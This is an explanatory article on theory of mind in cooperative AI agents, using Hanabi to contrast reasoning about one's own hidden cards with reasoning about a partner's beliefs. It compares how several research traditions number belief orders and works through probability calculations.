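# Zero-order and first-order theory of mind in AI agents: one's own knowledge and a partner's beliefs

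## Theory of mind, partial information and the game of Hanabi

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and intentions to others and to use them to predict or choose actions. Psychologists first applied the term to chimpanzees and then to children. Artificial intelligence researchers now also apply it to software agents that must cooperate when no team member has all the facts. Such an agent has to reason about what it does not know itself, and it may also have to reason about what its partner knows or believes. Many researchers call these zero-order and first-order theory of mind, though they disagree about where the numbering should start. Much of the work on both uses Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own.

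### Chimpanzees, children and false beliefs

Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They said that an individual has one if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this system of inferences a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videos of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that she credited the actor with a purpose and with knowledge of how to achieve it. But they also noted that Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or picking what she would have done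 in the actor's place, and they conceded that the experiment could not show which explanation was right. Tests of theory of mind in trained neural networks have the same problem, because a correct choice rarely shows what produced it.

A better test uses a false belief, so that a subject who answers from its own knowledge gets the answer wrong. Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, gave children such a test. The child sees a character put an object in one place and leave. While the character is away, the object is moved to a second place. The child then points to where the character will look on returning. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the original place in both of the study's stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since only about a fifth of the four- to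 six-year-olds' errors came with a failure to remember where the object had been.

The children who passed could usually also use the character's false belief to predict what he would do. When told that he wanted to mislead a rival about the object, they worked out that he would send the rival to its actual location. Later studies found that children all over the world shift from wrong answers to right ones, typically in the preschool years, according to the entry on theory of mind in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*. Whether apes understand false beliefs remains doubtful.

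Beliefs can also nest, as in "I think that you think the toy is in the drawer." Grammar allows any number of levels, but Premack and Woodruff put the limit of human comfort at about four.

### The rules of Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi as a test for artificial intelligence and described it as a kind of team solitaire. The 50 cards come in five colours (red, green, blue, yellow and white), each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Two to five players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards, or four when four or five people play, facing outward so that everyone except the holder can see them.

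On each turn a player does one of the following:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank to one teammate and points out every card in that teammate's hand that matches. The hint must be true, and at least one card must match. It costs one of the eight information tokens that the team shares.
- **Discard a card.** The card goes face up out of the game, the player draws a new one, and the team recovers a token. A player may not discard while the team has all eight.
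- **Play a card.** If it is the next card its stack needs, it stays on the stack. If not, it goes to the discards and the team loses one of its three lives. Either way the player draws a replacement. Completing a stack also recovers a token, if the team has fewer than eight.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one more turn. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25, but a team that loses all three lives scores zero. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) notes that some games make a score of 25 impossible, however well the team plays. Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because much of the early research let a team that lost all its lives keep the points for cards it had already played.

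### Two kinds of ignorance at one table

In this field, a belief is a probability distribution, a list of possibilities with probabilities that add up to one. Suppose Alice is playing with Bob, who tells her that one of her cards is a 5. There is one 5 in each of the five colours. If Alice can see none of them, she should give each colour a probability of 1/5. If she can see the red 5 in Bob's hand, red drops to zero and each of the others rises to 1/4. These probabilities are part of her zero-order belief, which covers the state of the world, including hidden facts about herself such as her cards. Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, compute this belief from the other players' cards, the hints so far, the discards and the stacks.

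Alice knows that Bob holds the red 5, but Bob does not. He may discard it, and then the team could never score the last point of the red stack. Whether Alice should use a token to warn him depends on what he believes about the card. The probabilities she assigns to his possible beliefs are her first-order belief. If she reasoned only from her own knowledge, like the three-year-old who expects the character to look where the object really is, she would see no danger.

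Hanabi suits the comparison well because the cards a player cannot see (her own hand) are different from the cards she knows her partner cannot see (his hand). The separation is imperfect, because Bob's estimate of his hand depends partly on the cards he sees in Alice's. Alice cannot see those cards, so she has to guess at them to work out exactly what he believes. Still, the game makes beliefs fairly simple to track. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, point out that beliefs in Hanabi attach to fixed positions in a hand and that the rules guarantee truthful hints. They built a benchmark from another card game, Yōkai, because it has neither feature.

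### What an action tells a partner

A hint carries grounded information, meaning what an action reveals by the rules alone, regardless of the player's habits. Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. It starts with eight hint tokens and can recover four by completing stacks (the fifth stack ends the game) and up to 17 by discarding. The team has 25 cards to play, and each hint gives either a colour or a rank. Although one hint can mark several cards, Bard and colleagues conclude that hints alone cannot identify everything the team needs.

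So players read more into an action than the rules imply. Suppose a teammate uses a scarce token to tell a player that one of her cards is red. Under the rules, she has learned only the card's colour, but she infers that her teammate wouldn't have used a token on that card now unless she could play it, so she plays it. When partners come to rely on such an added meaning, it becomes a convention.

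Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Bard and colleagues describe one in which Player 0 tells Player 2 that he holds a 2. The white stack needs a 2, so Player 2 will probably assume his card is white. It is actually the red 2, which can't be played yet because the red stack has not been started. Player 1, whose turn comes in between, sees the red 2 and realises that Player 2 is about to make a mistake. The sensible explanation for the hint is that she holds the red 1, probably as her newest card, and that Player 0 expects her to play it before Player 2's turn. She does, which makes the red 2 playable, so one hint token leads to two successful plays. Player 1 has to predict what a teammate will do because of a false belief, as Wimmer and Perner asked children to do, and then work out what another teammate intended by causing that belief.

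### Policies and the Dec-POMDP

The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) lists the model's parts, which map onto Hanabi as follows.

| Part | Meaning | In Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The members of the team | The players |
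| States | Everything true of the world at a moment, with probabilities for the starting state | All hands, the order of the deck, stacks, discards, tokens and lives |
| Actions | What each agent can do | Hint, discard or play |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the state and the actions | The rules for moving cards and tokens |
| Reward function | One number per step, which the whole team shares | Points |
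| Observations and observation function | What each agent perceives, and with what probability | The table and everyone's hand but one's own |
| Horizon and discount factor | How long the process runs, and how much later rewards count | The length of a game |

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Its input is normally the agent's whole history of observations and actions, because the current view of the table doesn't show earlier hints or what prompted them. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives observations and rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase its expected total reward. The policy is often a neural network, and learning can take billions of moves.

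Hidden information makes the search for a good joint policy enormous. If two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations at every step, then over three steps there are seven possible observation histories for each agent (1 + 2 + 4). Each agent therefore has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the pair has 16,384 combinations. Over five steps, the pair has more than four billion billion combinations. Amato uses such counts to show why the general problem is much harder than its single-agent version.

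Fuchs and colleagues observe that the Dec-POMDP has no formal statement of what agents believe about each other's mental states. A policy maps a history to an action, and the model does not specify what happens in between. A network might therefore play Hanabi well without anything inside it that resembles a first-order belief, or it might develop one in training because it helps, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

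### Familiar partners and strangers

In self-play, researchers train or test an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it was trained with. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. In these two-player games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy (one that neither side gains by abandoning) guarantees the same minimum result whichever equilibrium the opponent has learned. Team games provide no such guarantee, because how well a policy performs depends on the teammates' policies.

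Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem of coordinating with a stranger using a game with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever and earn a point if they choose the same one. Agents trained together through self-play settle on a lever and score 1.0, but agents from separate training runs usually fail when paired because each run settled on its lever arbitrarily. In a second version, one lever is worth only 0.9 points. Self-play agents avoid it because the others are worth more, but strangers do better by choosing it. Both can recognize it as the only different lever, whereas picking at random among the other nine gives an expected score of 0.11.

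Researchers measure this weakness by cross-play, which means testing agents with partners from a separate training run. For two joint policies A and B in a two-player game, the score is the average over both ways of mixing them:

$$\mathrm{XP}(A,B)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)\right]$$

Here J is the expected total reward, and A₁ is the part of A that plays in the first seat. A self-play score far above the cross-play score means that the agents rely on private conventions. The separate runs usually differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training, so the agents seem too similar to count as strangers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying the code of one training method in eleven ways. In Yōkai, cross-play averaged 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations,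 which supports the practice of varying only the seed, for one method in one game.

Zero-shot coordination is the task of designing a training method for agents that must work well together when they first meet, despite being trained separately. The designers may agree on the method beforehand but not on the resulting policies, and the agents get no practice games together. In the related problem of ad-hoc teamwork, an agent can learn about its partners while working with them, and the partners may not have been trained to work with strangers.

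*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) argues that coordinating with strangers requires theory of mind, because an agent must consider which conventions, if any, its partner is likely to follow. The lever game suggests that this claim is too strong, at least for simple cases. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains an agent with partners whose labels for interchangeable things, such as the nine equal levers, are shuffled at random, so the agent learns to take the 0.9 lever. The method's designers thought about strangers, but the trained agent can make that choice without representing anyone's beliefs.

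### The claim in the Hanabi Challenge

Bard and colleagues made a similar claim about Hanabi, writing in their abstract that new techniques for theory-of-mind reasoning would be "crucial for success in Hanabi" and in broader collaboration, especially with people. Their argument rests mainly on how humans play. Beginners point out teammates' playable cards in their first game, apparently because they understand that teammates cannot see their own cards. They also play cards they have only partly identified, trusting that the hint had a purpose. Written guides to advanced conventions justify each convention by what the other players will believe and intend.

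Bard and colleagues' experiments with learning agents gave the claim some support. The best learning agent for two players, the Bayesian Action Decoder, explicitly tracks what all players commonly know about the cards, including what each action reveals. It averaged 23.92 points, against 22.73 for a large conventional learner that doesn't track this. Bard and colleagues called the result only suggestive, because the Decoder had been run only on the two-player game and one small artificial game. When they paired conventional learners from different training runs, scores fell sharply, in some pairings to almost zero.

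One of Bard and colleagues' own results counts against the claim that theory of mind is crucial in Hanabi. WTFWThat, a hand-written program, averaged 24.89 points with five players and got a perfect score in over 91% of games. It uses a prearranged code that packs facts about everyone's cards into each hint, much as in the puzzles where prisoners guess the colours of their own hats. The code depends on who can see which cards, but no player has to work out why a teammate acted. A team that shares a code can therefore play almost perfectly without reasoning about intentions. If theory of mind is crucial anywhere in Hanabi, it is more likely to be with partners who share no code. Bard and colleagues were more careful in their conclusion, where they claimed only that people seem to rely heavily on such reasoning when they pick up Hanabi and play it.

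The stronger version spread more widely. Fuchs and colleagues began from the "apparent necessity" of theory of mind for efficient play, and *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models playing Hanabi, still treats the hidden hand as a natural test of theory of mind. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that agents from separate training runs now reach near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi. Learned agents can evidently succeed with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method, but this does not show that they form any belief about what those partners know.

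## What "zero-order" and "first-order" mean in different research traditions

Alice sees that Bob holds a playable card and doesn't know it, so she gives him a hint. Some researchers would call the reasoning behind her hint first-order theory of mind. Others would call it second-order, and both labels are used for it in one benchmark for language models. Researchers differ in what they count, as well as in whether they start at zero or one. Some count how many beliefs are nested inside one another, while others count how many rounds of "what will my partner do?" an agent works through before it acts.

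### Beliefs inside beliefs

Fuchs and colleagues assign each belief an order based on what it is about. Alice's probabilities for her own cards have order 0, her estimate of Bob's probabilities for his cards has order 1, and her estimate of what Bob thinks she believes has order 2. They write these as $b_0^{i}$, $b_1^{ij}$ and $b_2^{iji}$, where the subscript gives the order and the superscript lists whose beliefs are nested, starting with the person who holds the belief. The order does not depend on how Alice formed the belief or how she uses it.

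This scheme is a simplified version of the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, designed for agents that have to plan around one another. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the single-agent relative of the Dec-POMDP: one agent sees part of the state and keeps a probability distribution over the possible states. If a second agent is present, its actions can enter the model only as noise, meaning random changes in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi instead gave the first agent a belief about the second. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) states the definition compactly:

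$$IS_{i,0}=S,\qquad IS_{i,l}=S\times M_{j,l-1}\quad(l\ge 1)$$

Here S is the set of physical states, and M is the set of level-(l − 1) models that agent i considers possible for agent j. Agent i's belief at level l is a probability distribution over the set IS, which contains only physical states at level 0 and every pair of a physical state and a level-0 model of agent j at level 1.

Such a model can be "intentional" or "subintentional". A subintentional model describes only behaviour, for example that the other agent picks every action with equal probability. An intentional model consists of the other agent's belief, possible actions, observations and rewards, and assumes that the agent acts rationally on them. Neither agent can see the other's model or change it directly, so Alice can change what Bob believes only by doing something that he observes.

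Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the levels with a game in which one door has a prize behind it and another has a tiger. An agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger door. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever anyone opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door again. With one move left, an agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

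If an agent playing alone hears two growls in a row from the left, it can be 97% sure, by Bayes' rule, that the tiger is there. Suppose there is also a second player, which the agent treats as noise, with a 20% chance on each turn that some door opens. The agent is then 95% sure, so it opens the right-hand door. But if the other player did open a door between the two growls, the first growl is worthless and the agent should be only 85% sure. Opening the door would then lose 6.5 points on average, whereas listening would lose 1. A level-1 agent may avoid this mistake, because it models what the other player believes about the tiger and whether someone with that belief would open a door. It can also use the creak of a door as evidence.

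The level-1 agent therefore uses two things that the level-0 agent lacks: an estimate of the other player's belief, and a rule for how that player turns a belief into an action. In an interactive POMDP with intentional models, raising the level deepens both together. This takes a lot of computation, since a level-l agent that considers M models at each level has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. Fuchs and colleagues wanted a method that required little enough computation for reinforcement learning, so they kept the nested beliefs and dropped the model of how the partner chooses. Their order 1 therefore includes less than the interactive POMDP's level 1.

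### Steps of strategic reasoning

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game*, use the same terms differently. In their game, two players each have a token on a grid of nine tiles. Only the Sender knows where both tokens should finish. He moves first, and he can only tell the Receiver where her token should finish through his movements.

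A zero-order (ToM-0) Sender remembers how the Receiver responded to each sequence of movements and picks the sequence most likely to bring her to the right tile. De Weerd and colleagues compare this Sender to someone learning to use a coffee machine with unlabelled buttons. If a button once produced tea, he expects it to produce tea again, and he does not think the machine has a goal. A first-order (ToM-1) Sender asks how he would respond if he were a ToM-0 Receiver trying to find the right tile.

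Suppose the Sender moves right, up, left and left, and the Receiver goes to tile 6, which is wrong. The Sender's zero-order belief is that the same movements will bring her to tile 6 again. His first-order belief is that she has learned that tile 6 is wrong for that message, so she will go to a different tile. Both beliefs are probabilities for the tile she will choose, and they differ only in how the Sender arrived at them. For Fuchs and colleagues, by contrast, beliefs of different orders are always about different things.

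De Weerd and colleagues also noticed that the order can depend on whether one counts knowledge or actions. Some linguists hold that listeners use second-order theory of mind when they reason that a speaker would have chosen the usual phrase if she had meant the usual thing. A Receiver in the grid game can make the same kind of inference from an unfamiliar message. De Weerd and colleagues count this as first-order because the Sender only has to predict which tile the Receiver will select, and can ignore whether the Receiver will *know* that it is the right one.

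*Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same definitions for Hanabi. A zero-order agent uses another agent's history to inform its actions, and a first-order agent uses a model of a zero-order agent.

Even researchers who study predictions of behaviour number them differently. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, use order 0 for an estimate of what others will do and order 1 for an estimate of what others expect the agent itself to do. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, call the partner's predicted action a first-order belief. Neither usage involves a belief about what the partner knows about a hidden card.

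### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Economists measure depth of reasoning in a similar way, usually to explain how people play a game for the first time. In one well-known experiment, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys the level-k models that researchers have fitted to such games. These models start from a naive player, called L0, who typically picks at random and so averages 50. An L1 player assumes that everyone else is L0 and picks 33. An L2 player assumes that everyone else is L1 and picks 22. L0 may exist only as L1's idea of the other players, and estimates usually find few or no actual L0 players.

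The cognitive hierarchy model, introduced in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), changes one assumption of the level-k model. A player who thinks k steps ahead expects the others to be a mixture of players who think fewer steps, from zero to k − 1. The model takes the proportions from a Poisson distribution, and Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. At that average, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to guess at random and 60% to think one step. She therefore expects an average guess of 40 and picks 27, compared with 22 in the level-k model.

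A ToM-k agent, like a level-k agent, is defined as assuming that its partner reasons one step less deeply than it does. De Weerd and colleagues' agents are more flexible because they can fall back on a lower order when that order's predictions have been more accurate.

A low level can have two causes. Someone who picks 33 may be unable to think further, or she may be able to but expect her opponents to be naive. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, argue that the term "level-k" obscures the difference between these explanations, and they give each player two numbers. One is the order of reasoning she carries out, and the other is her level, which determines what she believes about the levels of others. In their analysis, the standard prediction for a level-3 player follows only if she reasons to at least the third order. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people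 stop early mainly because they expect others to, but say the evidence is not conclusive.

Liu and Ziegler work in epistemic game theory, the branch of game theory that describes players' beliefs explicitly. In its numbering, a first-order belief is about what the other players will do, and a second-order belief is also about what they believe. Bob's uncertainty about his own cards would count separately, as uncertainty about the state of the world.

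### Benchmarks for language models

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, had language models play Hanabi and collected three statements about each hint. The hinter states why it gave the hint. The recipient states what it thinks the hinter intended, which Liang and colleagues call first-order theory of mind. The hinter also predicts the recipient's interpretation, which they call second-order. Another language model then scores how well the statements match. Because the numbering starts from intentions, it assigns no order to a player's uncertainty about its own cards.

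In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of household tasks in which agents have private information and can send only limited messages. They write K_a(φ) for "agent a knows fact φ". If A puts a bowl on a table and B has to confirm it, B must know that the bowl is there, which is written K_B(φ). If C has to verify that B knows, the formula has a second K around the first, K_C(K_B(φ)).

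In the text of their paper, Juneja and colleagues subtract one from the number of Ks, each of which describes what an agent knows, so learning a fact is "zeroth-order" and reasoning about what another agent knows is first-order. In their table of orders, they don't subtract one, so noticing a gap in one's own information is order 1 and acting on what a partner knows is order 2. Order 0 in the table is a purely physical goal for which nobody's knowledge matters. They also link their depths to level-k reasoning, although a K doesn't describe how an agent chooses.

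### Four acts in Hanabi

The table below applies each definition to four things a Hanabi player might do. The two benchmarks' numbers for hints come almost directly from their definitions, but most of the other entries require some interpretation. The level-k entries assume that an L0 hinter gives a random true hint and that an L0 recipient takes hints literally. These assumptions resemble a model in Crawford and colleagues' survey, in which naive senders are truthful and naive receivers believe them.

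| What Alice does | Nested beliefs | ToM-k | Interactive POMDP | Level-k | LLM-Hanabi | EnactToM (text / table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that she does not know her card | 0 | 0 | 0 | No level | Not scored | 0 / 1 |
| Infers her card from Bob's hint | 0 | 0, or 1 if she asks why he gave it | 0, or 1 if she asks why he gave it | 0, or 2 if she asks why he gave it | 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Gives a hint because Bob does not know his card is playable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Not scored | 1 / 2 |
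| Predicts how Bob will read her hint | 1 | 1, or 2 if he will ask why she gave it | 1, or 2 if he will ask why she gave it | 1, or 3 if he will ask why she gave it | 2 | 1 / 2 |

Some of the differences come only from where the counting starts. When motives are involved, level-k numbers are higher than ToM-k numbers because level-k starts with a more naive hinter. An L0 hinter picks a hint at random, so Alice can discover a motive only once she assumes Bob is at level 1. De Weerd and colleagues' ToM-0 Sender already picks messages for their effect, even though he thinks of the Receiver as a machine.

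The second row shows a difference that renumbering cannot remove. In an example from Walton-Rivers and colleagues, Alice holds the red 1 and the blue 1, and the red stack already has its 1. Bob points out her blue card. By the rules, she has learned only that this card is blue. But if Bob never gives hints about unplayable cards, it must be the blue 1. She can also infer from his choice to name the colour rather than the rank that she probably has another 1, because a hint about 1s would then have marked a card she cannot play as well.

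All of Alice's conclusions here are about her own cards, so they belong to her zero-order belief, and the nested-belief column, which describes the content of her belief, stays at 0. But she needed a model of how Bob chooses his hints to reach most of them, so the ToM-k column moves from 0 to 1, because it describes the reasoning she used about another player's choice.

The third row shows another difference between the two. Alice can give the right hint because similar hints have led to points before, without thinking about what Bob knows. She would then be a ToM-0 player, but an observer who saw only her move could not tell whether she had considered Bob's knowledge.

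### High on one scale and low on the other

If belief content and depth of choice are separate, it should be possible to build an agent that has either one without the other. Researchers have built both kinds.

Fuchs and colleagues' agent has a first-order belief but does not explicitly predict what its partner will do. The researchers calculate the agent's probabilities for its own hand and its estimate of the partner's belief, then feed both into Rainbow, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns how much reward each action tends to bring. The partner's habits affect the agent's choices only through the rewards it received in training. By the definition of ToM-k, this is a ToM-0 agent, even though its inputs include a first-order belief.

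Mu and colleagues' ToM-2 agent is the reverse case. It reasons two steps deep without any belief about what its partner knows of a hidden fact, because both agents see the full state of the game. In one of their games, two agents each choose A or B and score only if their choices differ. Suppose a ToM-0 agent would choose A. A ToM-1 agent predicts this and chooses B. A ToM-2 agent predicts that its partner will choose B, so it chooses A.

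This agent does have a nested belief, since it represents what its partner expects it to do, but that belief is about an upcoming action, not the state of the world. In Hanabi, Alice could not use the same recursion alone to work out whether Bob knows that he holds the red 5.

The two scales are harder to separate in Hanabi because what Bob does depends on what he can see. Walton-Rivers and colleagues had this problem when building a program that predicts its teammates' moves by running internal copies of them. They considered pairing it with a program that uses the hat-guessing code, which chooses hints by looking at every other player's hand. Player 1's copy of player 2 would then need to see player 1's cards, which player 1 can't see, so they didn't test that pairing. An agent could instead guess its own hand and give the guess to the copy, but it would be using its zero-order belief to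 estimate what its partner sees. Predicting a Hanabi partner well usually takes some of both abilities, even though they are defined independently.

From here on, the order of a *belief* refers to its content, and the number in *ToM-k agent* refers to the depth of the choice rule. A ToM-0 agent does not model its partner's reasoning, and a ToM-1 agent chooses as if its partner were ToM-0.

This affects how to interpret some published results. Liang and colleagues conclude that first-order theory of mind matters more for success in Hanabi than second-order. Their first-order score measures how well a player recovers the intention behind a hint it has received, which helps the player work out its own cards. Their second-order score measures how well a hinter predicts the recipient's interpretation, so it is closer to a test of first-order belief.

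## Reasoning about one's own knowledge

Alice forms her zero-order belief by counting. For each position in her hand, she rules out the cards that contradict a hint and weights the others by how many copies she cannot see. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) works through an example with one card. Hints have narrowed it to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, and the player can see a few other copies in her partner's hand and the discards. That leaves eight copies: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one each of the blue 2 and 5, and two of the blue 4. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s are playable, so the card is safe to play with probability 3/8.

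### Counting a whole hand

Cards in one hand come from the same deck, so each affects the probabilities of the others. Fuchs and colleagues give a formula for the probability of a complete hand C, given the hints H:

$$P(C\mid H)=\frac{\prod_{(c,h)}\big(n(c\mid h)\big)_{\delta(c,h)}}{\prod_{h}\big(N(h)\big)_{\lambda(h)}}$$

Here n(c|h) is the number of unseen copies of card c that fit hint h, and N(h) is the number of unseen cards of any kind that fit it. In hand C, δ(c,h) is the number of positions that hold card c under hint h, and λ(h) is the total number of positions that carry hint h. The subscripts mean that the count falls by one with each card drawn, so (5)₂ is 5 × 4.

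In one worked example, Alice has received hints that her five cards are red, green, red, 1 and 2. She also learns from each hint about the cards it did not point to, so she knows that her red and green cards cannot be 1s or 2s, and that her 1 and 2 cannot be red or green.

| Position | Hint | Cards still possible (unseen copies) |
|---|---|---|
| First and third | Red | Red 3 (2), red 4 (2), red 5 (1) |
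| Second | Green | Green 3 (2), green 4 (2), green 5 (1) |
| Fourth | 1 | Yellow, white or blue 1 (3 each) |
| Fifth | 2 | Yellow, white or blue 2 (2 each) |

The probability that she holds the red 3, green 3, red 4, white 1 and white 2, in that order, is

$$\frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{2}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{9}\cdot\frac{2}{6}=\frac{2}{225}$$

The third factor is 2/4 because the red 3 in the first position leaves four possible red cards, two of which are 4s. Fuchs and colleagues' appendix mistakenly uses 1/4 and gets 1/225, which is the probability of a hand with a red 3 in both red positions.

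Fuchs and colleagues also use a simpler approximation that draws each card as if the previous one had gone back into the deck. The third factor becomes 2/5 and the result 8/1125, a fifth below the correct 10/1125. For a hand with two red 3s, the approximation gives the same 8/1125, which is too high, and it allows two red 5s when only one exists. However, it lets a program sample each card separately without listing every hand, and they discard any impossible hands that result. If Alice only wants to know about one card, the approximation gives the correct probability here, since her third card is a red 4 with probability 2/5 with both methods.

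Their exact formula works here only because the hints sort the possible cards into groups that do not overlap. If Alice draws a card after the hints, it could be another red one, and the groups would then overlap. Fukushima and colleagues handle this case by weighting every complete hand that fits the hints and dividing by the total weight.

### Uncertainty, calibration and knowing that one does not know

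In a smaller example game, the deck has four cards: 1, 1, 2 and 3. Alice and Bob each hold one card and see only the other's. Only a 1 can be played. If Alice sees that Bob holds the 2, her own card is one of the remaining three, so it is a 1 with probability 2/3 and the 3 with probability 1/3.

Alice is uncertain because her probability is spread over two possibilities, but she can still be calibrated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains calibration as a match between confidence and accuracy, so answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Alice is calibrated if, when she puts the probability of holding a 1 at 2/3, she holds one two-thirds of the time.

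Calibration alone is of little use. A player who never looked at Bob's card could put the probability that she held a 1 at 1/2 every time and be calibrated, since half the deck is 1s, but her confidence would be the same whether or not she held one. Alice's confidence is higher on average when she holds a 1, because she puts the probability at 2/3 when Bob holds the 2 or the 3 and only 1/3 when he holds a 1.

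Fukushima and colleagues prove that a Hanabi player can get calibrated probabilities by counting the decks that fit what she has seen. This holds if the shuffle is fair, she relies only on what she has seen in the game, and her partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what each action openly reveals. Those decks are then all equally likely. In a simulation of more than two million plays with partners designed to meet the last condition, predicted and actual failure rates differed by 0.01 percentage points.

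Fukushima and colleagues examined 9,017 plays by people paired with each other on a public Hanabi site. By counting, 31.4% of the cards they played should have failed, but only 5.3% did. The players were not simply picking the card that counting rated safest, which would have failed 15.6% of the time on the same turns. Even with correct arithmetic, a player who relied on counting alone could be far too pessimistic about these cards. The site's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the difference is probably smaller among casual players.

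An agent can be uncertain and well calibrated without representing that it does not know something. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* defines it more narrowly, as control that uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process. If Alice represented her own ignorance, she would have a reason to ask or wait. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that language models need this kind of awareness to decide when to look something up.

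However, asking or waiting is weak evidence that an agent has such a representation. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) describes a common experiment in which an animal can attempt a task for a large reward or decline it for a smaller, certain one. *Metacognition* (Fleming, Dolan and Frith, 2012) classifies declining as an ordinary response to the task, and adds that even a report of confidence may come directly from information about the stimulus, without any representation of the decision.

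The tiger game shows how this can happen. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that an unsure agent listens even on its last move, when it can no longer use what it hears. It does so because losing 1 point is better than the average result of opening a door. A Hanabi agent that holds back a doubtful card may also be only comparing two expected scores. When the tiger agent has moves left, it does value listening for the beliefs that could result, which is arguably closer to representing its own ignorance.

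Better evidence comes from cases where performance and self-assessment vary independently. Fleming and colleagues cite brain damage that impairs people's judgement of their own accuracy but not their performance on the task. A good Hanabi score cannot provide such evidence.

### What a partner's silence reveals

Suppose that in the four-card game Bob may tell Alice what her card is, but he stays silent. The rules allow this whatever she holds, so counting still gives a 1 a probability of 2/3. But suppose Alice also knows that he stays silent with probability 0.1 when she holds a 1 and 0.9 when she holds the 3. By Bayes' rule,

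$$P(1\mid\text{silent})=\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times0.1}{\tfrac{2}{3}\times0.1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times0.9}\approx0.18$$

She now has good reason not to play the card. The odds were 2 to 1 in favour of a 1, but Bob is nine times as likely to stay silent if she holds the 3, so the odds become 2 to 9. If Bob stayed silent half the time whatever she held, the probability of a 1 would remain 2/3. If he had the opposite habits, it would rise to 0.95. As with an inference from a hint, her belief is still zero-order but depends on a model of how Bob behaves.

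In Hanabi a player must act every turn, but discarding a card instead of giving a possible warning can be informative. Bard and colleagues note that once a team has a convention for signalling a situation, not signalling indicates that the situation has not arisen. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found possible signs of this in agents trained to read a lot into a partner's actions. When these agents knew only a card's colour, held it for at least one more turn and then played it, the play failed 62 percentage points less often than counting predicted. The extra information could have come from the original hint or from the lack of a later warning, and the data do not show which.

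People also play cards that no hint has pointed to. Based on card counting, 68.5% of these plays by human pairs should have failed, but only 22.3% did. Silence explains only part of this gap, since more than half of the plays came straight after a hint about a different card, as in the finesse. The gap is clearest when that hint was about colour. For these plays, Fukushima and Puphal report a predicted failure rate of 69.6% and an actual rate of 5.7%.

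The same kind of inference can go wrong with an unfamiliar partner. When people played with computer programs, their unhinted cards failed 84.3% of the time, compared with the 72.2% expected from counting. Fukushima and colleagues caution that such a difference does not show what caused it. People may have read the programs' choices as if another person had made them.

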